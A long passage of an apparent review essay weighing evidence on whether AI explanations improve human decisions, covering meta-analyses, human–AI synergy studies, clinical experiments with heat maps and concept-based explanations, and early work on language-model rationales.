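| … in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| … in studies with a moderate risk | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| … in studies with a high risk | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| … with feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
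| … with similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| … with counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The 0.52 is the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation. The explanations added 0.09, an estimate based on 7,706 participants.

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points. Ten points is plausible, since luck alone can produce a standard deviation of about eight points on a 30-question test. Someone who would have made 70 correct decisions in 100 would make 70.9 with explanations, or about one more correct decision in every 110. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with explanations would score higher about 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if explanations made no difference.

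An effect this small helps to explain why single experiments disagree. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group, a quarter of everyone in the pool, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Most experiments are far smaller, so many would find no benefit even if it were real, and some would find harm by chance.

A gain of 0.9 points could still be worth having. A bank that makes 100,000 lending decisions a year would get 900 more right. But the bank would also have to pay for any extra time officers spent reading explanations, and Haag's figures don't include time.

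The gain is also probably smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by asking, among other things, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups properly, dropped participants afterwards or might have reported results selectively. The estimated benefit was largest in the four studies with the worst ratings and smallest in the 17 with the best, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Without the four worst studies, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. In the comparison with no AI, by contrast, the benefit was larger in the studies with the lowest risk of bias than in the others. So the evidence that AI predictions help people is much stronger than the evidence that explanations do.

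The differences between types of explanation are small enough to be due to chance. That doesn't show that all types work equally well, because the interval for counterfactuals includes both a moderate harm and a benefit larger than the overall average. Haag suggests that the type matters less than whether the information suits the task, which would fit the news-summary experiment, where purpose-built highlights helped and SHAP highlights did harm. This is plausible, but Haag did not measure how well each explanation suited its task.

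Most of these experiments seem to have measured much the same small effect, rather than large benefits in some settings and harm in others that average out to 0.09. Some individual results do point in opposite directions. By Haag's account, visitors to an art festival judged mushrooms better when the AI highlighted the relevant parts of the picture, while people deciding whether to invest in borrowers sometimes followed wrong predictions more readily when they saw explanations. Heterogeneity (I²) was 50 per cent across all 68 results. But when Haag removed the five most unusual ones, it fell to 15 per cent and the average barely moved, to 0.10. This is not conclusive, because removing extreme results is bound to reduce heterogeneity.

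The conclusion has also been stable as evidence has accumulated. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled only nine articles. They found that AI with explanations improved people's performance, but found no statistically significant effect of explanations compared with predictions alone. According to Haag, their estimate for explanations was similarly small and probably missed significance because there were so few studies.

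### Do explanations help people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, set a higher standard. They looked for human–AI synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people, the AI and the two together performed.

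People working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, an organisation that cared only about the measured outcome would have done better to leave the task to whichever was better at it. Heterogeneity was very high, at 97.7 per cent, and much of the pattern depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved on their results by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people worsened its results by 0.54.

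Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments on two tasks in which the AI was equally accurate, at 73 per cent. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. When identifying birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to override the AI. If so, to help people who are weaker at a task, an explanation would have to supply some of the knowledge they lack.

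There was no sign that explanations increased synergy. It averaged −0.25 in results with explanations and −0.21 in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

Explanations could have helped people even though the figures are negative. If they had raised accuracy on the hotel reviews from 69 to 72 per cent, for example, people would still have fallen short of the AI's 73. The gap of 0.04 between the two averages is the relevant measure of what explanations add, but it is crude. It compares a varied set of experiments that used explanations with another set that didn't, so differences in task, participants or AI could hide an effect. Each average is also uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. A benefit of 0.09 could easily go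 unnoticed, so the result doesn't contradict Haag's. Haag's result is better evidence of what explanations add, because it comes from comparing people who did the same task with the same AI.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. The same team has since built an automated meta-analysis of generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the results as of October 26, 2026, from 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. The overall pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

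This time, people gained more from working with AI when it gave an explanation, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). This does not overturn the earlier finding, because the gain is measured against people working without AI, not against AI working alone. As in 2024, the analysis also compares different experiments. Researchers who had the AI explain itself may also have chosen more suitable tasks or given people a more helpful system, and either could have produced the larger gain.

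The researchers call these analyses exploratory and say they don't establish causes. They tested many characteristics of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. They report no corresponding link between explanations and synergy. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. Errors by the AI agents are probably a lesser worry. A second agent checked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size, although the researchers' own checks were small. The finding is a good reason to run experiments on generative AI with an AI-only condition, but it can't replace them.

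### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Psychologists Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) replied to the 2024 meta-analysis in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They think the experiments were set up in a way that made poor results likely. They went back to the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants had been able to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 decisions with no practice. Only 10 of the papers included outcome feedback, where participants found out the right answer after each case.

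They argue that an explanation becomes useful once people can check it against results. A loan officer might notice that when the model rejects recent immigrants, the explanation is often "short credit history." If she also learns that many of these applicants repay, she can override the model when she sees that reason. Without that feedback, she would see the same reason but never find out that it is a bad one.

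The results fit this account. When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. When they had both, it was 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. On the face of it, people given explanations worked well with AI only when they also had feedback.

None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, however. Berger and colleagues are comparing experiments that gave feedback with experiments that did not, and the two sets may differ in other ways. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers added the other characteristics from the original meta-analysis to their model, but this check cannot account for differences that nobody recorded. The favourable figure also rests on only 24 results, against 148 without feedback, and its interval includes zero. The evidence that feedback is associated with better results is therefore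 stronger than the evidence that people with explanations and feedback achieve synergy at all.

Berger and colleagues go further and say that explanations increase synergy only when people can learn from feedback. Supporting this would require showing that people who get feedback do better with explanations than without them, but everyone in their main comparison had explanations, and only the feedback varied. They also report that feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations. The evidence for this is weak, because the data are only about 1.7 times as probable if feedback had no effect as if it had one. So feedback may help people use AI with or without explanations.

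The pooled numbers could also understate the benefit. Most papers report an average over the whole session, which mixes people's first attempts with their performance after they have learned. In three studies with data on each decision, people learned to follow the AI more when it was better than they were, provided they had useful information to learn from. It is less certain that this would happen at work. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. A bank, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted.

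### A large experiment in which explanations helped

An experiment outside Haag's pool did find a benefit, with far more participants than usual. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,302 American online workers in 2019 for *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*. Each worker read one sentence from a radiology report, with the sentences around it, and judged whether it described something normal or abnormal. One such sentence was "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus", which are two small bones in the ear.

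Of these people, 882 had no AI, 1,740 saw an AI's prediction, and 1,680 saw the prediction with the words it was based on. For a sentence about a clear ear canal and a normal eardrum, the explanation listed "normal" and "clear" as the words the AI associated with a normal diagnosis. The AI was a simple classifier that based its predictions on single words and pairs of words. The researchers used a good version, which classified 89 per cent of the sentences correctly, and a poor version, which classified 70 per cent correctly.

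At least three people judged each sentence in each condition, and the researchers scored the majority's verdict. Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by about 1.5. If 85 per cent of verdicts were right without explanations, for instance, about 90 per cent would be right with them. The uncertainty is large, despite the number of participants, because grouping people into majorities left only 1,048 verdicts to compare. Starting from 85 per cent, the true gain could be anything from half a percentage point to nearly eight. The standardised difference is about 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. That interval includes Haag's 0.09, so the experiment is compatible with the small average effect as well as with a larger one, though a majority vote is not quite the same measure as one person's score.

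For sentences that people without AI had got wrong, explanations raised the share of correct verdicts from 76.4 to 88.9 per cent when the AI was right, and from 25 to 50 per cent when it was wrong. Genc and colleagues report that people often reached the right answer when a wrong prediction came with irrelevant words, such as "left" or "canal". Advocates of explanations have always hoped that bad reasons would expose bad predictions in this way. The task was well suited to this because readers could quickly see whether the words were relevant to the diagnosis.

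There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Only 184 of the 1,048 verdicts concerned sentences that people without AI had got wrong, and the AI was wrong about a minority of those, so the rise from 25 to 50 per cent is probably based on a few dozen verdicts. Genc and colleagues conclude that explanations help most with these sentences because the effect was significant only there. But both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance. They also describe people as reconsidering their first impressions, although nobody gave an answer before seeing the AI's. The "first impression" in the analysis is the verdict of different people, who worked without AI.

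Other problems affect the main result. The researchers say they assigned participants at random, but they also say they released the tasks in successive batches, each with a single condition. People in different conditions may therefore have taken part on different days, and the workers available may have differed. There was also no placebo group, so some of the gain could have come from the extra sentence making people read more carefully. The paper also contradicts itself about when explanations help. According to its summary, they are more effective when the AI is confident, but in its analysis they had a clear benefit when the AI's confidence was low and almost none when it was high.

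Even so, the experiment had an AI-only condition and found a benefit where many others found none. It is reasonable evidence that naming the decisive words can help lay people classify a short text. A patient faces a harder task, because they have a whole report with several findings and no fixed choice between "normal" and "abnormal".

### What the averages leave out

The pooled results come mostly from tasks that are easy to run online. Haag included only classification tasks, in which people choose among set options and are scored right or wrong, so the average does not cover tasks such as estimating a price or ranking candidates. Haag also excluded studies that showed people explanations only after they finished a task, as a lesson for the next one. If explanations are better for teaching people than for guiding a decision in progress, as the chess experiment suggests they might be, the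 average would miss that benefit.

Accuracy was the only outcome, so the analysis could miss a rise in overreliance or in serious mistakes. On the other hand, some people in Haag's AI-only groups saw how confident the AI was in its prediction. If this helped them, explanations had less to add than they would in a system that shows only a prediction.

Nearly all the experiments Haag pooled put participants in the loan officer's position, so the 0.09 figure doesn't measure how much an explanation would help an engineer looking for a fault or an applicant trying to overturn a refusal.

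Few participants did the task for a living, so the average is also a weak guide to how explanations affect specialists. Only one of the 33 studies Haag pooled recruited people from medicine. Those participants diagnosed neurological disorders, as lay people did in a companion study, and explanations did not consistently make the diagnoses more accurate.

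## Do explanations help doctors?

The best-known case against explaining AI to doctors is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021). Ghassemi and colleagues argue that when a doctor is deciding about one patient, current methods are unlikely to make health workers trust AI, show them how it reaches its conclusions or expose its biases, although advocates expect all three. They would prioritize rigorous validation, by testing a model on large numbers of patients, including some from hospitals that did not supply its training data. They also warn against requiring explanations.

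### Validate or explain?

Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia and produces a colour saliency map, or heat map, with a bright patch over the lower part of one lung. Rudin's objection to saliency maps applies here, because the doctor can't tell what in that region raised the score. It could have been the cloudiness of infected tissue, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that she has to guess, and that people tend to assume the model used whatever they would have used. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who has found a lesion in breast screening and must decide whether to order a biopsy. She learns nothing from a map that highlights the lesion.

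The explanation may also be wrong, as Rudin warned. A hospital can measure a model's error rate directly through validation, which compares the model's predictions with what patients turned out to have. It has no similar record for checking heat maps, so a doctor who uses one to judge a doubtful prediction can't know how often the heat map is wrong. Validation can also catch faults that a plausible explanation conceals. Afroogh and colleagues mention models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose explanations led doctors to rely too much on the models. The models were detecting the hospital's working routines instead of the disease. A test in a hospital with different routines could have exposed this.

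Babic and colleagues made a similar argument the same year in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved use black-box models, so a rule requiring explanations would in practice require post-hoc ones. The black box would still make the decision, and doctors would wrongly think they understood it. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes their term for this, "ersatz understanding".

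*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) answers such criticisms one at a time. It argues that every technology fails in some circumstances, but people can still use it if they know what those circumstances are and how to respond. Evidence of failure can also lead to repairs. For example, researchers fooled SHAP by exploiting the fact that it runs the model on artificial inputs unlike any real patient. This suggests that SHAP should stop using such inputs. More broadly, the paper claims that validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of medical AI.

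Even if validation shows that a model is right about 90 per cent of patients, a doctor still has to judge whether it is right about the patient in front of her, and she can't do that from the overall figure. A model that does well in validation may also do harm in use if doctors follow it when it is wrong. But these are reasons to give doctors explanations only if the explanations help them recognise wrong predictions.

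Afroogh and colleagues, whose co-authors include Ghassemi, went further in 2026, arguing that post-hoc explanations for users cannot be fixed. They argue that an explanation detailed enough to be faithful is too complicated for a doctor to use, and that simplifying it enough to be usable misrepresents the model. They also state the problem formally. Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model to stand in for the first. If the two matched perfectly, there would be no need for both, as Rudin noted. If they don't, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

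The regress argument, that an incomplete explanation needs another explanation of what it left out, is the weakest part of their case. A tourist map leaves out most of a city, but people can still use it to find the station without a second map of what is missing. An incomplete explanation could be useful in the same way. Whether the omissions matter depends on the task, so it has to be tested.

Afroogh and colleagues propose verifying AI systems instead of explaining them. Specialists in each field would write standard tests, certify the systems that pass, record how accurate the predictions are in different settings, and continue to challenge the results. Doctors and patients would rely on a certified system much as they rely on paracetamol, which people have used safely for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. The researchers reject the compromise of keeping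 explanations and having specialists check them. They argue that if an explanation misdescribes the model, a specialist's approval only makes the false explanation seem more credible.

If specialists certify a system as a whole, the doctor still doesn't know which of its predictions to doubt, but checking every prediction means repeating each diagnosis, so the AI saves little work. A hospital could also validate a model and show explanations, so the dispute is about whether explanations of a validated model improve doctors' decisions, worsen them, or have no effect.

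### What explanations add to the same advice

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from 25 MRI scans. The surgeons worked first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI and 87.7 per cent with the prediction, a statistically significant gain. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant.

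The extra 0.8 points amount to one more correct grade in every 125. The heat maps led surgeons to change some of their answers, but 31 per cent of those changes were wrong.

Without the middle step, Jin and colleagues would have reported a six-point gain from "AI with explanations", and readers might well have credited the explanations. The 2018 trial by Lundberg and colleagues on low oxygen during surgery had no such step. All of the anaesthesiologists' improvement could therefore have come from the prediction, as nearly all of the neurosurgeons' improvement did.

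An experiment on insulin doses had a similar result. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave eight clinicians the records of 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. A panel of three specialists had chosen a reference dose for each case. The clinicians' doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 units when they saw the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 units when they also saw an explanation. Their doses with the explanation were significantly closer to the panel's than when they worked alone, but not significantly closer than with the recommendation by itself. The four junior clinicians clearly improved, while the four senior ones changed little. Confidence, on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.18 to 7.79 with the recommendation and to 8.49 with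 the explanation.

The experiment had only eight clinicians, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. But in both this experiment and the one with neurosurgeons, participants saw the explanations last, after they had already worked through the same cases. If practice had any effect, it probably made the explanations look more helpful than they were.

The insulin explanations were also unusual because the software that produced them had been adjusted to fit medical knowledge before the test. He and colleagues had specialists look for explanations that conflicted with that knowledge, then added constraints to make such explanations less likely. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved, from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The original software listed this as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense, whereas the constrained software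 listed it as a reason for a higher dose. Across a sample of cases, the share of items that specialists considered entirely correct rose from 52.5 to 74.3 per cent.

These constraints changed the explanation but not the model that recommends the doses. If the original explanation accurately described a mistake in the model, the constraints removed a warning that a doctor could have used. The specialists' ratings can't show whether this happened, because they measure whether an explanation agrees with medical knowledge, not whether it faithfully describes the model.

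He and colleagues also tested deliberately faulty explanations in ten cases, shuffling the listed factors and their weights without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the junior clinicians. In the fraud analysts' case, by contrast, placebo explanations did no measurable harm. But the benefit score for clinicians combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less sure after seeing a nonsensical explanation would lower the score without prescribing a worse dose.

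### Do explanations reveal the AI's mistakes?

An explanation that adds little on average could still be useful if it protects patients when the AI is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Some saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, with image explanations that could have shown them that the model was basing its diagnoses on the wrong things. Afroogh and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points and that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias.

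Afroogh and colleagues cite this result soon after asserting that explanations can impair people's ability to detect errors. But the 9.1 points are the combined effect of the biased predictions and their explanations, so the figure doesn't show that. The experiment does undermine the hope that doctors will spot a biased model by looking at what its heat maps highlight.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without added numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so flaws in the software that normally generates them can't explain the result. A possible reason comes from Nagendran and colleagues (2024), who tracked doctors' eye movements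 and found that the doctors paid no more attention to an explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) reports an alarming figure that needs careful interpretation. Ten clinicians each saw ten predictions of whether a COVID-19 patient needed hospital treatment or could go home, with three kinds of explanation for each. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, but the clinicians agreed with 86 per cent of all the predictions. Across the 100 responses, they must therefore have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, even if they accepted every correct one.

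That looks like severe overreliance, and the explanations may have encouraged it. But every clinician saw explanations, so nobody knows how often the same people would have accepted the predictions alone. The researchers also showed the five right predictions before the five wrong ones, so the clinicians had reason to trust the system by the time it began to fail. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, so some clinicians who agreed with a "wrong" prediction may have had a reasonable medical opinion.

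The most informative experiment on this question comes from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. The researchers had trained the model on sentences from real radiology reports, and its written explanations described the evidence for a finding in the same style. They randomised the order, so practice can't account for differences between the four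 conditions.

Across all the X-rays, no kind of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy, but decisions took longer with explanations. The average decision took 36 seconds with the suggestion alone, about 40 with a heat map, and about 43 with text, with or without a heat map.

This average combines two opposite effects. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. They were rating accuracy about the X-ray, not faithfulness to the model. An explanation could contain correct information even when the advice was wrong, for example by accurately describing a real shadow on the lung but attributing it to the wrong disease. Explanations with more correct information made people more accurate when the advice was right, but less accurate when it was wrong, because they persuaded people to accept it. People were 10.1 per cent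 more likely to agree with wrong advice if it came with a relatively correct written explanation than if it came with no explanation.

A poor explanation of correct advice also made people less likely to accept the right answer. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with heat maps than with no explanation. When they did match, a heat map and text together raised accuracy by 4.3 or 6.3 points (the paper gives both figures).

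A doctor can't choose to look only at explanations whose quality matches the correctness of the advice, because she would first have to know whether the advice was right. A system's developers have more influence over how often the two match. Kayser and colleagues selected their cases so that good and bad explanations were about equally common. A system might help overall if its explanations were usually sound when its advice was right and visibly poor when its advice was wrong, but it would do harm if its explanations were just as good when its advice was wrong.

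Written explanations alone misled people the most when the advice was wrong. People who saw only text were then 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Written explanations were also the most popular. Participants thought the AI with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

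### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

The best evidence that explanations can help specialists comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Dermatologists distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles by looking for established visual signs. The researchers had dermatologists mark these signs on images and trained a classifier to detect them. Its explanations name a sign and outline where it appears on the skin. A dermatologist can look for the named sign in the outlined area, so the explanation is easier to check than an unlabeled bright patch.

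The experiment had 76 dermatologists, several times as many as most studies of this kind. Each diagnosed 16 magnified skin images, eight of melanomas and eight of moles, while seeing only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images while seeing both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation. The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements, using a webcam for online participants and a dedicated device for those on site.

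| Dermatologists | Number | AI-only (%) | With explanations (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 51 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 0.018 |
| On site | 25 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 0.31 |
| **All** | **76** | **79.9** | **82.7** | **0.013** |

The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that people identified correctly. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The p-value implies that the true average gain is probably between about 0.6 and 5 points. On the scale Haag used to pool experiments, the effect is roughly 0.24, well above Haag's average of 0.09. The gain on site was close in size to the gain online but was not significant by itself, probably because few people took part on site. Experience made no difference to how much a dermatologist gained.

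Every dermatologist saw the explanations second, so the gain of 2.8 points may not be due to the explanations. If it is, it could matter a great deal in melanoma, where early detection saves lives, and it would be an exception to the disappointing results with heat maps.

Chanda and colleagues recognise the problem and argue that it is probably small. They did not tell the dermatologists that the images were the same, the rounds were three weeks apart on average, and earlier studies found that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The researchers acknowledge that those studies were of radiology. More importantly, people can improve at a test without remembering any particular image. By the second round, the dermatologists had used the software before and knew what the task involved. They may also have noticed that melanoma was unusually common. Half of the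 images showed a melanoma, compared with 22 per cent of the collection that supplied most of them and far fewer of the marks that a dermatologist sees in ordinary practice. Someone who began by expecting mostly harmless moles could have adjusted that expectation by the second round.

Such an effect wouldn't need to be large, because 2.8 points on a test of 16 images is less than half an image per person. The order could equally have made the explanations look less helpful, if people were bored and less careful the second time. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. If half the dermatologists had seen the explanations first, practice would have helped both conditions equally. A group that saw the AI-only version twice would have shown how much people improve without explanations.

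The dermatologists' eye movements don't settle the question either. When they agreed with the AI, their eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 points per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. The explanations may have led them to examine the skin more carefully, or may simply have added more to look at on the screen.

An earlier experiment by the same group found a gain that was not statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the later one did better. Its classifier was more accurate, and the dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, whereas in the earlier experiment they also had to rate their confidence and trust. The later explanations were also shorter, showing only the sign the classifier was most confident about instead of every sign it had detected, however doubtful. The shorter explanations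 could plausibly have helped, since a confident detection is more likely to be correct and a single sign is quick to check. But several things changed at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them made the difference.

If the benefit is real, it may come from having a second piece of information about the patient's skin rather than from understanding the AI. The classifier produces its diagnosis and its list of signs as separate outputs of the same network, so a listed sign is not necessarily the reason for the diagnosis. In providing extra information, the explanations resemble the purpose-built highlights that helped people match news summaries to articles. Even with the explanations, the dermatologists did not clearly outperform the classifier, which scored 86.5 per cent on the larger set of images from which the 48 in the experiment came.

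Research on prostate cancer offers some support for explanations in medical terms. Ud Din and colleagues compare three studies of radiologists reading prostate MRI scans. In one, ten radiologists found feature attributions hard to understand and clinically useless, mainly because they highlighted the wrong places. In another, attributions did not help ten radiologists detect tumours. In the third, by Hamm and colleagues (2023), seven radiologists used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts and scored the scans more accurately. The contrast is encouraging, but the studies also differed in design, and seven radiologists are too few to support a firm conclusion.

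### How much of the evidence is good?

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They rated the risk of bias as low in eight studies, moderate in 13 and high in 31. (These add up to 52, so they apparently counted one study twice.) The main weakness was that the studies had few participants. Thirty-three had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as high risk. The review omits the experiments by Kayser and colleagues and Chanda and colleagues, but it is the broadest survey of its kind.

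Of the 34 studies in the review that explicitly measured clinical decisions, 23 found a positive effect, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found a negative effect. But the review included studies that compared AI with explanations to no AI at all, as well as studies that tested AI without explanations. It lists the neurosurgeons' experiment as positive because of the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, although 5.2 of those six points came from the prediction alone. An unknown number of the other 22 positive results may also be due to the AI's predictions rather than its explanations.

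Of the eight studies with a low risk of bias, five measured outcomes such as satisfaction, understanding or perceived usefulness. The largest of these five, with 118 participants, included no medical experts. In another, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask doctors for their opinion.

None of the three remaining good studies of clinicians' decisions found that explanations improved them. One is the neurosurgeons' experiment. In another, Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) showed 28 clinicians an AI's assessments of possible breast cancer with increasing amounts of explanation. The clinicians were less accurate when they saw maps of the tumour's location, with or without further detail, than when they saw the simplest AI-only display.

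In the third, Carlile and colleagues (2020) installed an AI for detecting COVID-19 pneumonia, with heat maps, in a working emergency department. The AI was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. This is useful evidence about how doctors respond to AI during a busy shift, but weaker evidence about explanations, because doctors who pay no attention to a prediction have little reason to study an explanation of it.

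There is even less evidence on safety. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect doctors from wrong advice. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both positive studies used explanations very different from the usual heat map. One gave ten doctors arguments for and against each diagnosis. The other gave 16 doctors similar past cases to compare with the patient's, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. Ud Din and colleagues think such designs work because they make doctors weigh alternatives. They may be right, but the two studies tested only 26 doctors in total, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

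None of this evidence concerns what happens to patients. In their review of imaging studies, Ud Din and colleagues found none that followed patients to see whether explanations led to fewer missed cancers, fewer needless biopsies or better recoveries. Only four of the 51 studies tested explanations in a prospective clinical setting. The insulin experiment has the same limitation. Although a hospital in Shanghai has used that system since December 2022, He and colleagues judged the explanations by comparing doses on past records with a panel's choices, not by measuring patients' blood sugar afterwards.

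One obstacle to such a trial is the number of patients it would need. Suppose hospitals randomly assigned patients to doctors who saw predictions alone or predictions with explanations, and compared how many diagnoses were correct. They would need about 26,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain as small as the neurosurgeons', or about 3,000 in each for a gain as large as the dermatologists'. Both numbers would rise if each doctor treated many of the patients. A trial that measured recoveries and deaths would have to be even larger, because those depend on much besides the diagnosis.

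## Do written explanations from language models work better?

When Kayser and colleagues gave doctors an AI's suggestions about chest X-rays, the doctors preferred written explanations to heat maps, but the written ones misled them more when the AI was wrong. A specially trained model produced the written explanations in that study. A general-purpose language model can write a rationale for almost any decision, so a bank or hospital can now attach reasons to every recommendation at very little cost.

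A rationale can express things that a feature attribution can't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a model that checks a factual claim against a piece of evidence. An attribution might highlight the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA", which shows the reader only that these words mattered. A rationale can explain that the verdict depended on the same name appearing in both the claim and the evidence.

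A language model's written explanation may not describe what the model computed, as Sarkar argued. Sun distinguishes this property, faithfulness, from plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people, and utility, which is whether it helps them do what they are trying to do. Models' written explanations are usually plausible, but that doesn't guarantee that they are faithful or useful.

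A loan officer may still be able to use an unfaithful rationale. Suppose a language model recommends refusing an applicant because she missed three payments last year. The officer can check her file. If it shows the missed payments, he has a reason to refuse her, however the model reached its recommendation; otherwise, he has a reason to distrust the recommendation. The hope is that people will check rationales this way, as they would check a colleague's argument. But even a careful officer could not find out whether the applicant's address had swayed the model, because the model could cite the missed payments either way.

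A written explanation may persuade people to accept an answer without checking it. A language model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, note that it can also make an explanation more persuasive without being any more confident in the prediction. An officer who judges recommendations by how convincing the text sounds will accept more good ones and more bad ones.

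### An experiment with 101 radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

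The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and the researchers left its mistakes in. Of these, 24 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another 30 saw a differential diagnosis, a list of the five most likely conditions with a short justification for each. The remaining 23 saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

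| Format of the advice | AI right (%) | Gain over no AI (points) | Right advice followed (%) | Wrong advice followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75 | 5.0 | 81–90 | 25–31 |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65 | 2.5 | 75–88 | 63–80 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 91–94 | 30 |

Only the first diagnosis in the list of five counts as the AI's advice in the table. The ranges show how the rates depended on whether the explanation itself was correct.

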